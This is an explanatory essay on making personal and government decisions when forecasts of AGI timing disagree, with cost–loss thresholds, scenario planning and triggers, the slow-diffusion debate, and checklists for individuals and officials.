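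Here p is the chance that AGI makes his savings worthless, which is lower than the chance that it arrives. Even if he were 90% sure of AGI before his retirement, he would also have to be almost certain that it would make his savings worthless to justify no longer saving. If he thought AGI had a 50% chance of doing so, p would be 45%, so he should keep saving. Someone who gives AGI a 30% chance by 2035 can sensibly both take the course and pay into a pension.

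Small changes to the accountant's case show when the choice of forecaster matters.

| Change to her case | Threshold | Institute's experts (10–15%) | AI researchers (about 30%) | Metaculus users (55–60%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | Too close to call | Take it | Take it |
| The course is worth half its cost to her even without AGI | 6.25% | Take it | Take it | Take it |
| The course would prevent only half the loss | 25% | Don't | Take it, narrowly | Take it |
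| AGI by 2035 has only a 40% chance of costing her the job | 31% | Don't | Too close to call | Take it |
| Both of the last two changes | 62.5% | Don't | Don't | Don't, narrowly |

If her threshold is between about 15% and 55%, she has to decide which forecasters to trust, so their definitions and track records are worth studying. Outside that range, she would do better to work on her own estimates of cost and loss. These are often the least certain numbers in the calculation, and she knows more about them than any forecaster does.

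She may also be able to avoid the choice. A short introductory course might cost a tenth as much and show her whether she likes the work. If taking the full course in 2029 would still leave her time to finish it and benefit from it, she can wait and see how AI develops.

### Scenarios, triggers and conditional forecasts

Governments also have to make decisions when forecasts disagree, but with more options and longer delays. Sarma and colleagues recommend that officials use forecasts to build scenarios, as defence planners do. Planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because such a conflict is plausible and would have severe consequences. For AI, an official might write one scenario with AGI in 2029, another with AGI in 2050, and a third in which capable AI arrives early but employers adopt it slowly.

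The official can then separate measures that help in every scenario from those that make sense in only one. Government experts who can test AI systems are useful whenever AGI arrives. Strict near-term safety rules make sense if AGI arrives early, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense if it arrives late. A measure that is worth taking even without AGI has a threshold of zero.

Measures that depend on when AGI arrives need a trigger, an observable event that prompts officials to reconsider. Sarma and colleagues give two examples, AI completing several-week software projects on its own and AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume AGI will arrive late, but both need more precise wording before officials could apply them. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude leads about a quarter of its measured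 model research, under human supervision. Officials would have to decide whether that counts as automation and whether one company is enough.

The right kind of trigger also depends on the policy. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a threat before it goes on sale, so security measures should respond to tests of what AI can do. Support for workers can respond to falling wages or employment, but governments have to prepare this support in advance because improving unemployment insurance can take years of legislation.

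A trigger can come too late. If a retraining programme takes four years to set up and the trigger goes off two years before the job losses, the programme opens two years after them. A more sensitive trigger would leave more time but cause more false alarms. Under the shortest timelines, annual reviews are too slow and, as Sarma and colleagues admit, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready. In that case, they advise starting immediately with whatever officials can finish quickly.

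Past milestones are also a reason to avoid triggers that set off an automatic response. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. People usually dispute the significance of a result when it happens. A reasonable compromise is for the trigger to require a named official to decide how to respond within a fixed period, and to explain any decision to do nothing.

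Forecasts are more useful to such an official if they show what a decision would change. If she is considering a centre for testing AI models, she could ask forecasters for the chance of a serious AI accident by 2030 with and without it. In an invented example, one forecaster answers 7% with the centre and 10% without. If an accident would cost 50 times as much as the centre, the expected saving is 0.03 × 50, or 1.5 times the centre's cost. Another forecaster, who expects slower progress, answers 3% and 4%, which makes the expected saving only half the centre's cost. This disagreement affects her choice because the centre is worth its cost only under the first forecast.

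She can score only one of each forecaster's two conditional forecasts, because she will either build the centre or not. Forecasters may also reason that governments build testing centres when AI looks dangerous, and so give a higher chance of an accident with the centre than without it. She can reduce this second problem by asking them to suppose that a coin toss decides whether she builds it.

Preparing for everything also has drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues point out that badly designed rules can favour large companies over new ones and hold back defensive uses of AI, and that nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. If the size of a possible disaster is enough to justify every precaution, there is no limit on spending.

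### The case for planning on slow diffusion

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, think planners should pay less attention to when AGI is invented and more to how slowly people put it to use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes their claim that "transformative economic and societal impacts will be slow", on a timescale of decades. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* separates four stages: a new method, a product built on it, early adoption and adaptation. Each stage takes time, and a good result from a model doesn't show that anyone has built a useful product.

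Their evidence includes about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most still use decades-old statistical techniques, partly because mistakes can have serious consequences and complex models are hard to check. They also cite a study which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

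The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes this evidence but replies that the most aggressive users, rather than the most careful ones, set the pace. Hospitals were slow to buy specialised prediction tools, but in one study 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their employer having decided to adopt it. Another study found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The group also expects AI companies to adopt their own systems first and use them to build better ones, with little regulation to slow them.

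The two sides are partly measuring different things. A lawyer who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user but uses it for very little of their working time, so the surveys of doctors and lawyers don't show that AI is about to replace them. The argument about AI companies is stronger, because research inside a company can speed up long before the rest of the economy changes. It supports an early date for more capable AI, but is weaker evidence of how soon an accountant's employer will reorganise around it. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 forum post, adds that a gradual start doesn't prove that later effects will be gradual.

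Slow diffusion is therefore a good reason to lower the estimated loss in a decision about jobs, as in the table, where AGI has only a 40% chance of putting the accountant out of work. But as Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, it is not a reason to delay security measures, because an attacker can misuse a new capability without waiting for any organisation to adopt it. They want governments to spread defences across society. They would set a high bar for measures that restrict AI companies before any harm has occurred, or that bypass the normal lawmaking process. They think early tests of new models can still be worthwhile, because the tests give defenders time to prepare.

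Kapoor and Narayanan also object to weighing catastrophic AI risks by probability, because there are no similar past events or precise models from which to calculate one. Their objection matters little to the accountant, who would make the same choice at 30% as at 60%, but it matters a great deal when the possible loss is enormous. For example, a measure that costs $1 and would prevent a $1 million loss is worth its cost if the probability of that loss is above one in a million, and nobody can tell whether the probability is that high.

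The AI Futures Project answers that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of one before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter at 40% or more. The project argues that being very unsure is no excuse for acting as if there were no danger. That is a fair argument for doing something, but it doesn't show how much to spend.

Officials can act without settling this dispute, because both sides support transparency requirements for AI companies, whistleblower protections, mandatory incident reporting and international cooperation.

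### A checklist for an individual

1. Write down the decision and the last date on which you could make it.
2. Name the event that would change the outcome. "My employer no longer needs accountants" is more useful than "AGI".
3. Estimate what preparing would cost and what it would save you if the event happened. Divide the cost by the saving to get your threshold.
4. Find two or three recent forecasts that rest on different evidence, and convert each into a chance by your year. Leave out any that you can't convert.
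5. Lower those chances if AGI could arrive without causing your event in time.
6. If all the results are on the same side of your threshold, follow them. If they are on both sides, look for a cheaper or reversible step first.
7. Be strictest with choices that are hard to undo, such as leaving a degree, taking on a large debt or ending a pension. Act only if even the forecaster least favourable to the choice supports it.
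8. Choose a date for looking again, and write down what would change your mind.

### A checklist for an official

1. State who can take the decision and how many years would pass before it had any effect.
2. Decide whether the policy concerns what AI can do, how widely people use it, or what it does to the economy. Use forecasts of that stage only.
3. Write at least three scenarios, including AGI within three years and slow adoption over decades.
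4. Start now on measures that are worth their cost in every scenario.
5. For the rest, ask forecasters what would happen with the measure and without it.
6. Give each trigger an exact level, a source of data, a named person and a deadline for the decision.
7. Subtract the time you need to act. If the trigger would come too late under your shortest scenario, begin the slowest part of the work now.
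8. List who would bear the cost if AGI came late, and give restrictive measures an expiry date.
9. For security, plan on the earlier of the plausible dates and test models before their release.
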